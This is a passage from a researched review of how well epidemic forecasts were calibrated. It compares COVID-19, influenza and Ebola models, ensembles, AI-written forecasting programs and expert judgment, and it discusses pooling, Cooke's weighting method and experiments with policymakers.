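| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% | 22% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

Most of the modelling teams were overconfident. Excluding the ensemble and the baseline, half of the models had 95% intervals that contained less than 78% of the outcomes, and three had intervals that contained less than 35%. Only the ensemble came close to the right coverage at both levels.

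Seventeen individual models predicted deaths more accurately than the baseline, which repeated last week's number, but 15 of them had worse 95% coverage than it did. The teams behind those 15 overestimated how much better their forecasts were than the baseline's.

CDC used the ensemble in its public communications, and officials who relied on it received ranges that contained the actual outcome nearly as often as stated. Ranges from a single team's model were usually less reliable, so if officials who relied on one were too sure of what was coming, their overconfidence came partly from the forecast.

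Deaths are probably easier to forecast than cases, because they follow infections by weeks. The intervals on the hub's case forecasts were also generally too narrow, especially when case numbers were changing fast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that public communication of the case forecasts paused during the study period.

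### Australia's weekly forecasts

Australia relied on a small group of teams under government contract instead of an open hub. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 100,000 of the group's predictions from July 2020 to December 2022. The teams forecast daily cases in each of the eight states and territories up to 28 days ahead. Four teams contributed, though seldom all at once. Each week they reviewed one another's output and left out any model version that looked unreliable, so the results reflect the teams' judgement as well as their models.

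The ensemble's calibration varied from wave to wave, so a good record in one wave did not guarantee good intervals in the next. In 2020 and 2021, while Australia was suppressing the virus and cases were few, almost exactly half of the outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals. In early 2022 the omicron variant BA.1 arrived as the country was reopening. The government had most reason to want reliable intervals then, but they became too narrow, and the forecasts were first too low and then too high. In the later waves of 2022 the intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide.

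### Further ahead and around the peak

The Australian group measured error on a logarithmic scale, where it is roughly the relative error. The average error was 0.18 in the first week of the forecast, 0.29 in the second, 0.40 in the third and 0.50 in the fourth. It rose by nearly the same amount each week, as expected from the growth formula, in which an error in the reproduction number multiplies the forecast by the same factor each week.

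In the American death forecasts, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at that distance was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week figure. The largest part of the increase came from outcomes higher than forecast, because the models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again. The baseline, which repeats the latest number, worsened even faster. Eleven models beat it at one week and 19 at four, so the models had a greater advantage over it at four weeks, even though they were less accurate.

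Forecasts did worst when the trend changed. American models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals covered at least 95% but were very wide. CDC warns in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) that its ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

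The Australian forecasts were more often too low than too high two to four weeks before a peak, and tended to be too high from a week before it to a week after. They put the BA.1 peak about two weeks too late. Two teams suspected that their assumptions about immunity and how many infections testing detected were wrong, so they changed them and refitted their models. The other inputs then shifted to compensate, and the forecasts stayed much the same. As Castro and colleagues had warned, many combinations of inputs fit the same rising curve.

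A model can predict a turn in cases if it uses information that is not in the case counts. On 11 June 2022, the Australian forecasts showed cases falling everywhere. Five days later, the forecasting group received genetic data from New South Wales, which allowed it to estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. The next forecasts showed cases rising, although reported cases were not yet doing so. Reported cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. Moss and colleagues write that the forecasts helped convince officials that the decline would not last.

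Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on turning points chosen in hindsight. A model that predicts a dramatic change every week will look accurate in the few weeks when one occurs, but an official who follows it all year will get many false alarms.

### Why combining models helps

The American ensemble ranked in the top half of the models for more than 75% of its forecasts, even though it ranked first less often than any other model. The Australian ensemble, usually compared with three models, came first or second about two thirds of the time. On days with at least one case, though, the statistical model from Monash University had about the same median score as the ensemble. No model consistently beat the ensemble, and a model's recent rank did not reliably predict its next one, so an official could not have known in advance which model would do best.

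Combining forecasts works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If four models make independent errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the four reduces the typical error by only 21%, and adding more such models can't reduce it by more than 29%. Epidemic models tend to err together because they draw on the same case reports and miss the same new variants. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), which analyses the correlations among COVID-19 models, therefore recommends building ensembles from diverse models.

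Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether giving more weight to the models that had done best lately improved forecasts of American influenza admissions over three seasons. They weighted the models by their scores over the previous two, four or six weeks and compared the results with CDC's unweighted ensemble, which takes the median of the submissions. At least one weighted version did better each season, but the successful version varied. The weighted median based on six weeks was the best national version in 2023–24 but did worse than the unweighted ensemble in 2024–25. They conclude that the unweighted median may be preferable until another method does consistently better.

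Their results again show that more accurate forecasts are not reliably better calibrated. The table compares the most accurate weighted version for the whole country with the unweighted ensemble.

| Season | Reduction in weighted interval score | 95% coverage, unweighted → weighted | 50% coverage, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3% | 81% → 79% | 58% → 58% |
| 2023–24 | 9% | 91% → 93% | 44% → 40% |
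| 2024–25 | 20% | 92% → 96% | 70% → 76% |

In the last two seasons, coverage of the 95% intervals improved while coverage of the 50% intervals got worse. The 2024–25 ensemble's 50% intervals were too wide and its 95% intervals slightly too narrow, so widening or narrowing every interval would not have fixed both. The differences are small, however. In 2024–25, the change from 92% to 96% amounts to four forecasts out of 84.

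### What the Australians changed in their reports

The Australian group sent the government 152 weekly reports over three and a half years, and changed the charts when it thought readers might misunderstand them. The main chart showed each day's range as shaded bands. Readers could mistake the edge of a band for a predicted course of the epidemic, so the group drew several randomly chosen simulated curves on top. The bands also obscured the timing and height of the peak, for the reason Juul and colleagues had identified, so the group tried charting the peak's date and size separately. It also plotted the previous forecast against the new data to help readers judge how far to trust the current one.

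When Victoria tied easing restrictions to thresholds for the 14-day average of cases, the group calculated the share of simulated curves that met each threshold by each date. This gave the state government a probability of meeting each threshold its decision depended on.

These changes were sensible, but the group lacked the capacity to formally test how officials interpreted the reports. It relied instead on conversations with them, which were easy to have because several modellers sat on key public health committees. McCaw and Plank (2023), in *The role of the mathematical sciences in supporting the COVID-19 response*, add that the outputs also passed through formal government processes. Any benefit from the charts is therefore hard to separate from the benefit of having modellers on the committees.

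### Scoring scenarios that did not happen

Scenario projections are made for several sets of conditions, at most one of which can come true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each covering 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

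A projection may be wrong because of its scenario's assumptions rather than the model. For example, if the scenarios assume that 70% or 80% of people get vaccinated and 76% do, neither scenario matches what happened. A flawed model can also produce an accurate projection. If it overestimates the danger of a virus and the scenario assumes too many vaccinations, the two errors may cancel out.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* scored only the projections whose assumptions stayed close to reality. It excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which happened in seven of the 14 rounds and, on average, 22 weeks into the projection. It then kept the scenarios that best matched the data on vaccination and variants. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

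Even in that favourable selection, the 95% intervals of a typical individual model covered only about 40% of outcomes, while the ensemble's covered 78% to 80%. The ensemble did so much better partly because of how the hub combined the forecasts. Suppose one model forecasts 100 to 200 admissions and another 400 to 500. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 250 to 350, which is unlikely under either model. The hub instead averaged the models' probabilities, so the combined range stayed wide when the models disagreed.

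The ensemble's error was 39% to 58% lower than that of a naive projection of no change, depending on whether the target was cases, admissions or deaths. Its error was 41% to 104% higher than that of forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. The projections correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, but they identified only 24% of the increases. They failed to predict the timing and size of the delta wave, despite correct assumptions about how transmissible delta was, but predicted the first omicron wave well.

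The selection of scenarios is open to question because there were no good data for checking the assumptions about distancing measures, and choosing scenarios after the event could make the models look more accurate than they were. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections whose assumptions were judged closest to reality did not perform best, so some of the others were accurate despite less realistic assumptions. The evaluation also did not test whether the projections correctly showed how much difference a measure would make, which officials often need to know. Rerunning the models with the conditions that occurred would be a cleaner test of the models themselves.

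Ordinary forecasts have a milder form of this problem. The Australian forecasts assumed that policies would stay the same for four weeks. When a new policy could explain the gap between forecast and outcome, Moss and colleagues considered the forecast a success. This is reasonable, but it lets modellers decide which of their own errors count.

### The latest respiratory seasons

Short-term influenza forecasts still performed poorly at the peak. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that coverage was lowest for 30 December 2023, when hospital admissions peaked, and that the models with high coverage were often, but not always, the most accurate. For COVID-19 in 2024–25, *season summary 2025*, from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that most teams' 50% intervals had coverage between 40% and 60%, with more teams below 50% than above it. In New Zealand,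 modellers produced weekly 28-day forecasts for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) from May to October 2025. They judged in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) that their real-time analyses had performed reasonably well.

CDC's seasonal outlook, which combines expert opinion with scenarios, had mixed results in 2025–26. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, peak combined admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV were within 20% of the previous year's, as the agency expected. CDC expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, but it fell by more than half, from 4.2 to 2.0 admissions per 100,000 people. CDC also expected the RSV peak to be within 20% of the previous year's and counts this as correct, although the peak fell about 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0.

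The two COVID-19 scenarios differed in whether a variant that partly evades immunity would emerge. Their median date for the peak was about a week off, but they overestimated its size. No such variant spread widely, but that can't fully explain the overestimate, because one scenario assumed that none would emerge. CDC suggests that a large summer wave may have left more people immune, infections may have become milder, or hospitals may have tested and reported less.

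### Forecasts from AI-written code

Researchers have used large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to write programs, to forecast epidemics in two ways. *EpiLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to predict the numbers directly, and reports superior performance in its experiments. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google instead had a language model write forecasting programs. Their system generates many versions of a program, scores each on past data and develops the promising ones further. On COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, its average weighted interval score was 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of about 11%.

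That advantage came from how the AI system was tested. Hospitals often report late, so the count for the latest week can change considerably afterwards. The teams in the hub had to use the preliminary counts, while the AI system, tested after the season, used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed. The AI system and the ensemble scored the same where it changed by 1% or less, but the AI system scored 31% better where it changed by more than 25%. Of the 1,430 cases, the nine with the largest corrections accounted for a fifth of its total advantage.

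Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, then tested a revised system in real time, before corrected data were available. They combined several AI-written models into an ensemble and submitted its forecasts during the 2025–26 season. The ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leader board for all three. This is strong evidence that AI can now do work that used to require teams of specialists, though it covers only one season of familiar diseases, and relative performance can change markedly over time. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed Google's model among the contributors to the agency's influenza forecasts.

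The leader board does not show that the AI-written models were also better calibrated. The weighted interval score rewards both accurate medians and well-calibrated ranges, so a model can score well even if its ranges are poorly calibrated. One model in the American death forecasts scored 25% better than the baseline, although its 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes. InfluPaint, another AI system, also had poorly calibrated intervals at first. Described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it treats the rest of the influenza season as the missing part of a picture and fills it in. In 2022–23 it ranked in the middle of the field, but its 50% intervals covered only 36% of outcomes, partly because the weeks it generated did not join up properly with the observed ones. Its developers improved the method, and by 2024–25 it was among the top models.

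## Expert forecasts scored against what happened

Researchers can score an expert's forecast in the same way as a model's if they ask for a range before the outcome is known. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*) asked 140 experts living in the UK and 2,086 members of the British public four questions about the end of the year. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, plus one virologist. For each question, everyone gave a best guess, then a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

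| Question (to 31 December 2020) | Outcome | Median guess, experts | Median guess, public | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Public whose range did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

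On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the outcome, compared with the 3 expected from a well-calibrated expert. The experts were therefore overconfident, though much less so than the public, who averaged 0.5. Laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so skill with numbers alone does not explain the experts' advantage.

Recchia and colleagues recruited a loosely defined sample of experts through social media, and of the 140, 65 were statisticians and only 19 were epidemiologists. Presumably few were advising the government, and none had much incentive to be accurate. Participants also gave their best guess before their range, which tends to pull the range towards the guess and make people look more overconfident.

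A less obvious weakness is that the tests were not independent. All 108 experts who gave a usable range for deaths were tested against the same number. If the epidemic had killed 40,000 people by December, more of their ranges would probably have contained the outcome. Three of the four answers also relied on figures from one team at Imperial College London. The researchers estimated infections by dividing deaths by the team's fatality rate, used that rate again as the answer to the fourth question, and derived the third answer from the same team's figures. An error in those figures would affect all three answers.

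Even if the four questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 26% chance of getting two or fewer outcomes inside their ranges. Recruiting more experts would not help much, because they would all be forecasting the same four outcomes. The survey is good evidence that these experts' ranges were too narrow for 2020, but weaker evidence about experts' ranges in general.

Studies in other fields make the general conclusion more plausible. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges that professionals gave on questions in their own fields. In each of the review's 27 studies, fewer than 90% of the 90% ranges contained the true value, although the shortfall varied greatly and some questions produced underconfidence. The errors can also go in either direction. Experts expected too few deaths from COVID-19 in Britain, but published forecasts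 of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, by experts and models, were mostly too high. An official therefore can't correct for overconfidence by always assuming that things will be worse than the experts say.

It is unclear whether official advisers do better than the survey's volunteers. Weather forecasters, who quickly learn whether they were right, are well calibrated. One analysis of intelligence reports found that analysts were underconfident, possibly because they had to answer for their judgements. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were also more overconfident.

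### Ebola responders and two models

Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, questioned people much closer to the decisions. Their 15 experts worked for WHO, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Médecins Sans Frontières and the Congolese health ministry, and most had been in the outbreak area. The team held 40 interviews to collect forecasts for each month from November 2019 to March 2020 (one passage of the paper misprints the years), as an Ebola epidemic in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo was dying down.

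The experts forecast how many cases each of several health zones would report in the following month. They placed 20 chips, each worth a 5% probability, on ranges such as 0–1 or 2–4 cases. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate the probability that each zone would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases, then calculated probabilities for the same thresholds from two models fitted to the previous 60 days. Both models assumed that infection spread within and between zones. One allowed spread between zones at any distance, but less often over longer distances, while the other allowed it only between neighbouring zones.

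The researchers compared the forecasts by their Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. For December, the experts gave the zone of Mabalako an average probability of 82% of having at least two cases. It had 38, so the score for this average is (0.82 − 1)², or 0.03. They gave Mandima 72%, but it had no cases, so the score is 0.52.

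Overall, the experts' combined forecast scored about as well as the models. The experts did worse at the two-case threshold because they overestimated the chance that a zone would reach it. They also tended to underestimate the chance that a zone would reach 20 cases. In January, for instance, they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20, and it reported 22. Twelve of the 15 experts had both biases, while the models had no consistent bias.

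The experts were overconfident when they ruled out large outbreaks that then happened, but closer to overcautious when they expected a few cases in zones that stayed clear. Munday and colleagues suggest that the experts had learned from earlier in the epidemic, when the virus often reached a new zone and responders quickly stopped it.

A response team with limited staff also needs to know which zones are most at risk. The models ranked the zones slightly better than the experts did. In January the models gave Beni a higher chance of a larger outbreak than Mandima. The experts still rated Mandima as high-risk, although it had reported no cases in December and would report none in January.

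The experts also did better than both models in March, when no zone had any cases. The experts had broadly expected this, and the models scored badly. The experts could also name other zones they considered at risk, and their combined forecast for zones outside the main list beat the models every month. But only two of the zones they named, Butembo and Katwa in December, reached two cases, and only two of the ten experts interviewed had named them. Seven had named Oicha, which did not reach two cases.

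The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, because some gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to the day before. It also covered only five months at the end of one epidemic, with very few large outbreaks, so it provides little evidence of how well either would do while an epidemic is growing.

### People and models on the same COVID-19 forecasts

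Researchers submitted people's COVID-19 forecasts to the same hubs that collected forecasts from models. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. Usually about six people took part at a time, and just over half of all participants called themselves experts. On the weighted interval score, the crowd's two-week-ahead forecasts scored 11% better than the hub's ensemble of models for cases, but 26% worse for deaths.

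A plausible reason is that people know things that are hard to put into a model. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, the crowd adjusted fastest, perhaps because its members knew that a partial lockdown had begun and that testing rules had become stricter. Deaths, by contrast, follow cases after a delay, and a model can calculate its effect while people have to judge it by eye.

American results fit this pattern. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined forecasts from members of two forecasting websites with those of computational models in the first half of 2021. Adding the human forecasts improved predictions of cases but not clearly those of deaths. The comparison covered six forecasts of each, made while the epidemic was mostly declining. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative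 measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping group, reports that pooled human forecasts often outperformed computational models.

The pattern did not recur in Britain. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public tournament that ran for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, with 90 participants. When forecasts were scored on the raw numbers, the crowd did 5% worse than the hub for cases and 6% worse for deaths. When they were scored on the logarithms of the numbers, which makes the score depend on relative error, the crowd did 9% better for cases and 3% better for deaths. Scoring the raw numbers heavily penalised the crowd for overshooting the July peak, while scoring the logarithms gave more weight to the weeks when the hub had underestimated the rise.

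Familiarity with the disease may matter too. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) found in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* that people outperformed models on two American influenza seasons but did slightly worse than models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to most of the Americas.

In Germany and Poland, the crowd's forecasts were closer to the truth than those of the hub's models, but the crowd was even more overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The ranges barely widened for later weeks, although errors in a growing epidemic multiply from week to week. They were also narrower than the forecasting website's default range, which was based on recent changes in the data. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) likewise found that experts gave narrower ranges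 than a simple computational model.

### Are experts overconfident with a model in front of them?

In most of these studies, researchers did not show the experts a model, so the studies do not establish that experts who receive a model's output will be overconfident about it. Recchia and colleagues presume that few of their experts ran a model before filling in an informal survey. Some of the Ebola responders may have seen Munday's forecasts on a public website, but the study did not establish who had.

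*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed American modellers and asked how far they relied on models and experience as opposed to intuition. The median answer was 75% on models and experience. But this figure does not separate models from experience, and the experts may have consulted different models or built their own.

The British tournament comes closest. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly or forecast the effective reproduction number, R. If they chose R, the website gave them a model's estimate, which they could change, and a program converted their answer into forecasts of cases and deaths. The table shows scores for the two-week-ahead forecasts, relative to the hub's ensemble.

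| Method | Cases: score (lower is better) | Cases: coverage of 90% ranges | Deaths: score | Deaths: coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 69% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Forecasts through R | 1.20 | 62% | 2.10 | 46% |

For cases, starting from the model's estimate made little difference to coverage. The gap between 69% and 62% is only one of the 13 weekly forecasts. The forecasts of deaths through R were much worse, but this reflects the website more than the participants. It showed them the cases that their forecast of R implied, but not the deaths. The program also assumed that the share of cases ending in death would stay constant, when it was probably changing. Participants could not see or correct the resulting error.

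The tournament can't settle the matter, because participants chose their own method, most took part only once, and they were free to consult other models. Bosse and colleagues call for research into how a default forecast influences the people who see it. In their earlier German and Polish study, they suggested that seeing a model might improve people's ranges, the opposite of what we would expect from the Calgary engineers' claim.

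A better test would randomly assign experts to see a model's full range, only its median, or no model at all. Every expert would first state their own range, and those shown a model would then revise it. The revisions would show how the model affected their confidence. Comparing the revised ranges with the model's would show whether experts had narrowed a range that was already well calibrated. The forecasts would have to cover many unrelated outbreaks, since forecasts of the same outbreak are all scored against one outcome. Past outbreaks with the names removed would provide enough cases quickly, but would exclude the local knowledge that seems to have helped the Ebola responders. If the results are to apply to government advice, some participants should be people who give it.

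### Pooling experts' forecasts

Averaging experts' forecasts is one remedy for individual overconfidence that doesn't require changing how anybody thinks. McAndrew and Reich surveyed 41 infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020, about 19 of them each week, and averaged their probabilities with equal weights. This forecast, called a linear pool, ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions when compared with the individual experts. No expert who answered ten or more surveys had a better average rank.

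The modellers also forecast the number of confirmed American cases at the end of each week. All 13 of the pool's 90% ranges contained the outcome. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time if the outcomes were independent.

The individual modellers did much worse than this record suggests. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of cases scored worse than a naive one that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values anyone had proposed. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March forecast for 29 March. The actual count, 139,061, exceeded the highest value given by 15 of the 18 modellers. It also exceeded the upper end of the pool's 80% range, 81,500, so pooling did not always correct their errors.

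McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities, as the American scenario hub did for models, so the pool's range stayed wide when the experts disagreed. The German and Polish study averaged the ends of the forecasters' ranges, which produces a range about as wide as the typical forecaster's. This probably explains part of why its coverage was 55% and the American pool's was 100%, although the American experts also forecast less far ahead.

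The pool's wide ranges were useful early on. On 16 March 2020, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths from COVID-19, the pool gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 by the end of the year. The actual number was about 337,000. In late March, a model used by the federal government predicted 81,000. But the pool's 90% range started at 6,000 deaths in mid-March, and its upper end was 1.7 million two weeks later. An official could learn from these forecasts that a catastrophe was quite likely, but not how many hospital beds to prepare.

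As with models, pooling can't correct a mistake that most experts share. In the British survey, the typical expert expected less than half of the eventual deaths, so averaging more such forecasts would not have brought the result much closer to the actual toll. Adding models to the pool may help, because human and model forecasts have somewhat different errors. In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd and one further model to the hub's ensemble improved its score for two-week-ahead case forecasts by 10%, but made almost no difference for deaths. In the Ebola study, adding the models improved the experts' combined forecast at the two-case threshold, but worsened it for zones outside the main list.

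### Feedback and training

McAndrew and Reich's experts seem to have learned from their mistakes. In the first four surveys, the pool's median forecast of cases was on average 51% too low. From 9 March, the researchers sent the experts weekly feedback on their previous forecasts, and over the remaining nine surveys the average error was only 2.5%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so individual forecasts could have been further off. The improvement is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it the feedback caused, because there was no group without feedback and the experts had more data as the epidemic went on.

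Evidence for formal training comes mainly from geopolitical forecasting. Recchia and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers were exceptionally well calibrated in a forecasting contest run by an American intelligence agency. The project presented evidence that training and teamwork both helped, but it also selected and motivated its forecasters carefully, so a health agency should not expect the same result from training alone. A brief warning is probably not enough either. Munday and colleagues discussed overconfidence and other common biases with their experts at the first interview, but 12 of the 15 still showed the double bias described above.

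An easier option is to widen the experts' ranges after they submit them, as Bosse and colleagues suggest in the German and Polish study. This could work if the ranges are too narrow by a consistent amount, but Lin and Bier's review suggests that the amount varies considerably from question to question.

### Cooke's method

An agency could give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known procedure for this, called the Classical Model. To test how well experts judge their uncertainty, it asks them about ten "seed" questions from the same field as the questions of interest, to which the researchers know or will soon know the answers. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) used it in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* to forecast antibiotic resistance in four European countries. They had reason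 to doubt purely statistical forecasts, because an earlier set had overestimated one kind of resistance in 17 of 18 European countries.

For every question, Colson's experts gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into six intervals, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true values. If pᵢ is the expected share in interval i and sᵢ is the observed share, the discrepancy is

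I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

With N seed questions, the method compares 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. The resulting accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as large a discrepancy by chance. Here are three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th–25th | 25th–50th | 50th–75th | 75th–95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
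|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |

The method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights each expert in proportion to the product. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The researchers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Information scores vary much less than accuracy scores, so Carla could not make up for her misses by giving narrow ranges.

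*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports how this worked in a WHO project on foodborne diseases. Only 4 of its 72 experts (6%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies that used the method. Weighting a panel's experts equally gave acceptable accuracy, but the average information score dropped from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5. Cooke's weights raised it to 1.14 with only a small loss of accuracy. They beat equal weights on the method's combined score in 69% of 112 panels, but the panels shared many members, so they were far from 112 independent tests.

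Critics object that such comparisons favour Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier studies, but that the comparison used the method's own formula and the same seed questions used to set the weights. The WHO comparison has the same flaw. Defenders answer in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* with a reanalysis of 62 studies. It set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split, and Cooke's weights still performed better. The reanalysis avoids testing the weights on the questions used to set them, but it still relies on the method's own score.

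The small number of seed questions is harder to fix. Only two of the ten answers fell in different places in Ben's and Carla's ranges, yet Ben gets about 25 times her weight if their ranges are equally informative. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. It also cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. The accuracy score assumes that the seed questions are independent, which is doubtful if they all concern the same epidemic. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

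Much of the benefit may come just from asking experts for ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% compared with combining only their medians. Using Cooke's weights raised the improvement to 65%. An agency that asked its experts for full distributions and weighted them equally would get more than two thirds of that gain without any seed questions.

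In epidemic forecasting, researchers have found no reliable gain from weighting people by their record, though they used formulas other than Cooke's. McAndrew and Reich found no significant improvement over equal weights, because experts who did well in one survey often did not do well in the next. In the study by McAndrew and colleagues that combined people with models, the effect of weighting depended on whether the forecasts were of cases or deaths and on how missing forecasts were filled in. Cooke's method may still suit questions that a panel answers only once, such as how many infections come from contaminated water, if good seed questions exist. For weekly forecasts during an outbreak, an equally weighted pool is simpler and has so far done about as well.

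## Controlled experiments on how people use uncertain forecasts

Researchers can test how presentation affects the use of a forecast by randomly assigning people to see the same forecast shown in different ways. Any systematic difference between the groups must then come from the presentation. Most of these experiments recruit members of the public online. The best one with real decision makers took place at a climate conference.

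### Negotiators and climate models in Paris

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers at the UN conference in Paris in December 2015. About half were negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The policymakers already had an opinion about global temperature, saw what a group of models predicted, and then had to say what they now believed. A health official who receives projections from several modelling teams faces a similar task.

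Each policymaker first estimated the probability of four levels of warming in 2100, relative to pre-industrial temperatures, if countries kept their pledges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The researchers then specified a path for emissions after 2030, showed the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four probabilities again. Each policymaker saw the projections in one of three charts. All three had a box containing the middle 90% of the results and a line at the mean. The second chart added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third showed a dot for every model.

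The researchers measured how far apart two sets of four probabilities, p and q, were by their straight-line distance:

distance = √[Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²]

The policymakers' first answers were on average 0.41 away from the models' forecast, and their second answers were 0.32 away. They closed only about a fifth of the gap. Their second answers were closer to their own first answers (0.21 away) than to the models' forecast. About 19% adopted the models' figures almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers.

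The team repeated the experiment with European business students who had prepared to play delegates in a mock negotiation (the paper gives their number as both 113 and 140). The students started from similar opinions but moved further towards the models, and 25% adopted the models' figures almost exactly.

Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should have reported the models' forecast. By that standard, the policymakers gave the forecast too little weight. But the standard assumes that the spread of the models gives the right probabilities, which nobody can check for 2100. Groups of COVID-19 models often produced ranges that were too narrow, so a policymaker may be sensible to leave some probability outside the climate models' range. That doesn't explain why policymakers changed their estimates less than students who saw the same models.

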